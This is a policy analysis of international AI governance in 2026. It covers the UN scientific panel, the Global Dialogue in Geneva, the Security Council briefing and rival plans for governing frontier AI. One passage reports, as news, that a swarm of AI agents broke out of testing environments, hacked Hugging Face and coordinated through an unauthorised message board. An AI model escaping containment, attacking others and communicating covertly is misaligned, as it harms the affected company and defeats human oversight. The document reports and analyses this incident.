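The panel differs in almost every way from the expert group behind the *International AI Safety Report*, the study that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. But neither group needs governments to approve its text line by line, unlike the UN's climate panel, which needs this approval for its summaries.

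| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Britain appointed the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who works with about 100 writers. Some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them |
| Limits on nationality | None | At most two members from any country |
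| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Opportunities, risks and effects of all civil AI |
| First results | Interim report after six months, in May 2024 | Preliminary report in July 2026, 21 months after governments promised the panel |

The UN's method gives countries without AI companies a say in what experts study. It also limits the United States and China to two members each, although most of the people who have built frontier models live in those two countries. Britain's method was faster and let the chair recruit for technical knowledge, but the British government, which had its own interest in AI, paid for the secretariat and chose the chair. Officials elsewhere could fairly object to one country making that choice.

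The panel released its first assessment on 1 July. Its 40 members wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Stanciuc's *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (2026) summarises the assessment's central claim: the scientific understanding that governments need to regulate AI lags behind what AI systems can do. The panel also warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

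This diagnosis is close to the safety report's, but the safety report goes much further into particular dangers, with long sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Its February 2026 edition, which focused on risks that emerge at the frontier, reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a finding gives a regulator something specific to ask a company about.

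The UN panel has to cover much more, including the effects of AI on jobs, languages and inequality, in fewer pages and with fewer people. Severe risks are one subject among many, which reflects what most of its readers want to know. The preliminary report was written in three months, so it is a poor guide to what the panel might do with more time.

One panel member, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said developing countries lack the capacity to test models, audit their security and help set standards. According to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), a Chinese-language article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, he added that China is helping to fill the gap through the UN. Panel members serve as individuals, and one remark is little evidence about the panel's independence either way. His point about testing is still sound, since a government that cannot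 examine a model has to trust the company that made it or another government that can.

### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The panel presented its report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López, who also leads the UN's new cyber forum, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, chaired the Dialogue. According to the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, consultations began in January and Tammsaar hoped the meeting would be "AI's San Francisco moment". The phrase refers to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter.

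The Dialogue's mandate is far more modest. According to the United Nations' official *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website, governments and other participants meet to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and lessons, and hold open discussions. They cannot adopt rules, instruct a company or open treaty negotiations. The chairs write a summary on their own authority, as the chairs of the CCW's first informal meetings on autonomous weapons did. Under Resolution 79/325, the chairs are also to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance around the time of the second session. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

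Attendance was the Dialogue's clearest success. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The chairs' summary gives lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Even 163 countries is almost six times the number at Bletchley Park, and the participants included more than 60 ministers.

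Participants agreed most readily on access. Many governments wanted computing power, data and skills, and wanted to shape AI as well as use it. The legal scholars think access is the theme where the Dialogue could produce real commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. Funding will be the difficulty, as it was in the cyber talks.

Human rights divided the participants more than the summary suggests. CADE lists the protection of rights among the recurring themes, but the scholars found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the written statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries in the UN. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law. A chair's summary can include both views, whereas participants negotiating a text would have had to choose between them.

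Severe risks came up in the speeches. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety first among four priorities, and a UN preview reproduced in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) included the question of whether AI could benefit everyone without catastrophic harm. But the legal scholars found that the governments' statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, and the June exchange had left the question of a permanent forum to the Assembly.

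Reluctant governments could easily accept this meeting because it carried no threat of new obligations. It gave developing countries a hearing they had not had at the summits of 2023 and 2024, and it placed no demands on the few companies and governments that control the most capable models. In November 2026, governments had to vote on the UN's role in AI, having reached consensus in 2025. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

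## The dispute over where frontier AI should be governed, September to December 2026

In July 2026, the month of the first Global Dialogue, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September the UN's scientific panel had described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the Assembly's opening week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches that week, up from five speeches four years earlier. Governments and companies spent the autumn arguing about who should set rules for frontier AI.

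### Six plans

| Plan | Who is in | What would bind | Who would check | Relation to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing yet, though signatories want mandatory tests before release | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a new institution | UN members would explore creating the institution |
| OpenAI's coalition, 21 September | The United States as leader, with other governments | Common standards | The coalition would have to decide | Could exist without it |
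| Türkiye's convention, 22 September | Any UN member | A treaty, for states that ratify it | The negotiators would have to decide | Negotiated there |
| China's position, 23 September | Every country | A framework with broad agreement | Fu Cong, its ambassador, named no body | The UN as main channel |
| US–China arrangement on AI incidents | The two countries | Notice of incidents that affect national security | Each would rely on the other | Outside it |
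| Britain's Manchester Compact, 30 November | The G20 first | Shared principles | Independent checks, in a form still to be agreed | Outside it |

Only the Turkish plan would clearly create legal obligations, and nobody has drafted the treaty.

The call from Norway and Finland attracted the widest support. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and outside evaluation. They did not name an authority that could force a company to run the tests, and the word "binding" does not appear. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities passed certain thresholds.

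The first signatory was Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who was foreign minister when Norway started the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. Unlike the 2007 Oslo declaration, the AI call has no deadline and promises no treaty, so it is closer to the declarations of the AI summits.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The signatories therefore hold at most 10 per cent, so any rules they adopted for their own developers would cover little of the technology. Their leverage comes mainly from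 being customers that American companies want to keep.

OpenAI published its proposal on the same day. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company wanted the United States to lead an international coalition to coordinate standards. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues had suggested an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A coalition would be quicker to set up than such a body and would leave the lead with the government that already regulates OpenAI.

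### The Security Council briefing

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the 23rd. Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation describes the 2026 meeting as the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

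Four outsiders spoke, and three of them asked for some form of incident reporting. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and now co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for standards for measuring capabilities and for rapid incident reporting. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and a notification system for serious incidents. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest summary of these speeches.

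Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new global structures, and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump had said the day before that the country would reject efforts to control the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

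China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, Xinhua reported in Chinese. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

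For now, this position requires little of China. Fu supported better regulation and cross-border cooperation in general terms, but he did not offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors. Because the United States had refused, nobody needed to ask China to do so. In the same speech he invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has set up in Shanghai. China is supporting the UN while building its own forum, much as the Netherlands and South Korea do with military AI.

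Among the other permanent members, France wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the company heads were right and that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Russia had said almost the same about autonomous weapons two weeks earlier.

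The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, but any permanent member can veto such a measure. Liberia's ambassador argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it affects war and sovereignty, and that the Council should act before a disaster. The Council set a precedent for a narrow measure in 2004, when it required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons is similar enough to that resolution that the five permanent members might accept it, since none of them would give up anything it openly wants. Broader limits on frontier models would face Kratsios's objection.

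### Pacing and gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the same meeting that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously. But he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this speech and others.

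Governments outside the West and China took different positions. Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules. Nigeria's vice-president refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI, and his foreign minister signed the Norwegian and Finnish call.

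There is some evidence for Dar's warning. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), US government action left two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. No international rule was involved, and foreign users' governments had no formal say. A country that fears gatekeepers therefore has reason both to want an international body and to distrust one, depending on who would run it.

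Some researchers would rather give more countries their own models. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can either adopt foreign systems and depend on whichever state controls them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind. The memo recommends that these "bridge powers" pool their computing capacity, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. This would give them more influence in any negotiation, but it would also add another competitor to a race that many of the same governments want to slow.

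### Washington, Beijing and the G20

The United States rejected global structures but was willing to deal with China directly. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was calling the outcome a narrow deal on AI incidents.

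A channel of this kind depends on each government telling the other about a problem, perhaps an embarrassing one, and it gives third countries no right to hear about it. Australia, for example, would not learn through the channel about an American agent in an Australian database. The channel's strength is that the two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. It could also begin quickly, whereas the UN's directory of cyber contacts, a similar channel for all countries, took nine years to open.

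Britain chose a larger group, the G20, which brings together the largest economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Assembly in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards in 2027. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

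The best argument for the British plan is that all six of the large countries Stanciuc listed as missing from the September call belong to the G20. Their membership is also the main difficulty, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States or Russia could weaken the text, as Russia weakened the CCW mandate. Even if everyone accepted the principles, they would not be legally binding. Britain has also kept in touch with the governments behind the call, and on 12 November it agreed with Norway to work together on AI, including international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

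Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, reports that governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Companies had made similar promises about testing at the Seoul summit in 2024, and some missed their own deadline.

By 24 November, two months of diplomacy had not changed the main positions. That day Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the new UN bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports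 that China repeated the same day that the UN should be the main channel.

### One institution or many

Scholars had considered the same choice before governments did. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared a single international organisation for AI with many separate bodies, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. A central organisation would have more political weight and would spare governments from having to follow many meetings. It would also be slow to set up and hard to change afterwards, and strict rules would make it harder to attract members. Trade talks illustrate the slowness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by about a quarter, while the round that began in 1986, with many more participants, took 91 months.

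They advised that a well-designed organisation for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one might be worse than none, because governments would find it hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and suggested watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward*, Roberts and colleagues (2024) thought rivalry between states and the weakness of existing international organisations would block ambitious new institutions of the kind later proposed. They preferred to strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. Koh and Walton (2026) put more weight on urgency, arguing in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company leaders' warnings make immediate legal work necessary.

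Experience since 2020 partly supports both sides. Fragmentation did continue. The closest test of centralisation is the cyber talks, which governments merged into one permanent forum. Small delegations benefited, which supports the efficiency argument, but the forum's consensus rule will be very hard to change.

Almost all the autumn plans include incident reporting, which is one sign of self-organisation. It appears in the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Paris pledge, the Manchester Compact, the US–China arrangement and the requests of Bengio, Altman and Amodei. But the parties could agree on the idea and still build separate systems. A company might report to its own government, which might warn China and nobody else, while the Paris signatories used another definition of a serious incident. Bengio's request for a common definition is modest, and a universal body could meet it without limiting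 anyone's models.

### The nuclear comparison

Many people who want a strong international body for AI have nuclear institutions in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are one kind of military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and software is hard to detect. Hatz answers that the differences can also be instructive, because they can show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the same division between those who welcome the analogy and those who call it a distraction.

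In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which an international organisation would have controlled uranium and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, attribute this to the Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance, and conclude that rivals will not regard such a proposal as fair. China's complaint about "small circles" and Pakistan's about gatekeeping resemble the Soviet objection. The United States, which in 1946 had offered to give up its lead under conditions, refused to discuss conditions in 2026.

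The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons succeeded two decades later. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the weapons. The two governments agreed on a draft in 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty in 1968. On this model, the United States and China would first reach an agreement between themselves, and the UN would then open it to all countries. Their arrangement to notify each other of accidents might be a beginning, though it falls well short of restraint. Boudreaux and colleagues think a wider agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

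The treaty also let only five countries keep nuclear weapons. Pakistan never joined and built its own. A similar bargain on AI might reduce the danger but still lead some countries to reject it.

### What carries over from weapons and cyber security

Frontier AI most resembles the earlier cases in that few countries hold the technology. The landmine treaty could save lives without the great powers, but a country that paused its AI work alone would mainly fall behind those that continued. The United States is therefore what Underdal called a pivotal party. It has an effective veto even in forums where it can be outvoted, because it holds three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and a rule that left it out would achieve little.

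Private companies play a different part in AI governance than they did in the weapons cases. No mine manufacturer asked the Security Council for stricter rules, as Altman and Amodei did, although both may also hope that common rules would restrain their competitors. Companies are also easier to regulate than armies. The American government needed no treaty to make two models unavailable in June, and a single national law could cover most of the leading developers outside China. Decisions in Washington therefore matter more than in any of the weapons cases, and foreign governments have reason to put as much effort into influencing them as they do into the UN.

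Campaigners also have few victims to show to diplomats. Chris Clark's pictures from Lebanese villages helped to change the cluster munitions talks within weeks. The AI incidents of 2026 harmed a company and exposed a government database, and most people would struggle to picture either. The ban on blinding lasers did not depend on victims, but the Pentagon had little use for that weapon, while American officials believe they have a lot of use for frontier AI.

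A more technical difference is that anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them. The landmine treaty's members could count the mines they destroyed, but if a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief takes them, no government can be sure of having deleted every copy. Rules that apply after release would therefore come too late for the most dangerous capabilities, which supports the emphasis on tests before release. Delangue and Fu both want more open AI because it spreads access, so this precaution conflicts with what many developing countries hope to gain.

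Because AI models can be copied, it is hard to verify who has them. Building a frontier model is easier to detect because it takes large amounts of specialised hardware. Several of the proposals in Hatz's review would control advanced chips as governments control uranium. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If it is right, checking compliance with an AI agreement could be easier than with one on autonomous weapons. Inspectors would still need permission to enter data centres that companies and armed forces guard closely, and in September neither the United States nor China offered that access.

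### Diplomatic time and technical time

One measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete about half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster towards the end of that period. The table applies the seven-month rate to several diplomatic processes.

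| Process | Duration | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| From the first Global Dialogue to the second, in May 2027 | 10 months | 2.7 times |
| Landmine treaty, from Canada's invitation to the text | 11 months | 3 times |
| Cluster munitions treaty, from the Oslo meeting to the text | 15 months | 4.4 times |
| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, to November 2028 | 24 months | 11 times |
| UN cybercrime treaty, from the first session to the final draft | 30 months | 20 times |

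At this rate, an agent that could do one day's work at the start of the CCW mandate could do more than two weeks' work by the end. Even during the landmine treaty talks, the quickest of these negotiations, the length of task an agent could do would have tripled. The months in the table cover only the drafting. The cybercrime treaty took five years from the Assembly's first vote to its adoption of the text, so a Turkish-style convention that began in December 2026 might be ready for signature at the end of 2031.

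The measure covers only software tasks and is more than a year old, and a longer task is not necessarily more dangerous. Forecasts for the next two years are more dramatic and less certain. Teige (2026), in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, expects automated AI researchers to surpass the leading unaided human teams during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That would be within about a year of the CCW's new mandate, and possibly before the Dialogue's second meeting.

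A treaty that banned AI models above a fixed size or test score could be out of date before it took effect. A duty to report incidents or to test models before release would stay current for longer, provided a technical body could revise the tests. Governments have used this arrangement for space debris, where the UN text refers operators to guidelines that the space agencies keep updating.

Another option, proposed in the Norwegian and Finnish call, is to convene states when models pass a certain threshold rather than once a year. Governments would have to agree on the thresholds beforehand, and developers would have to report truthfully when they crossed one. This could be done without settling the larger dispute about global governance, but the two countries with most of the laboratories developing these models have not signed the call so far.
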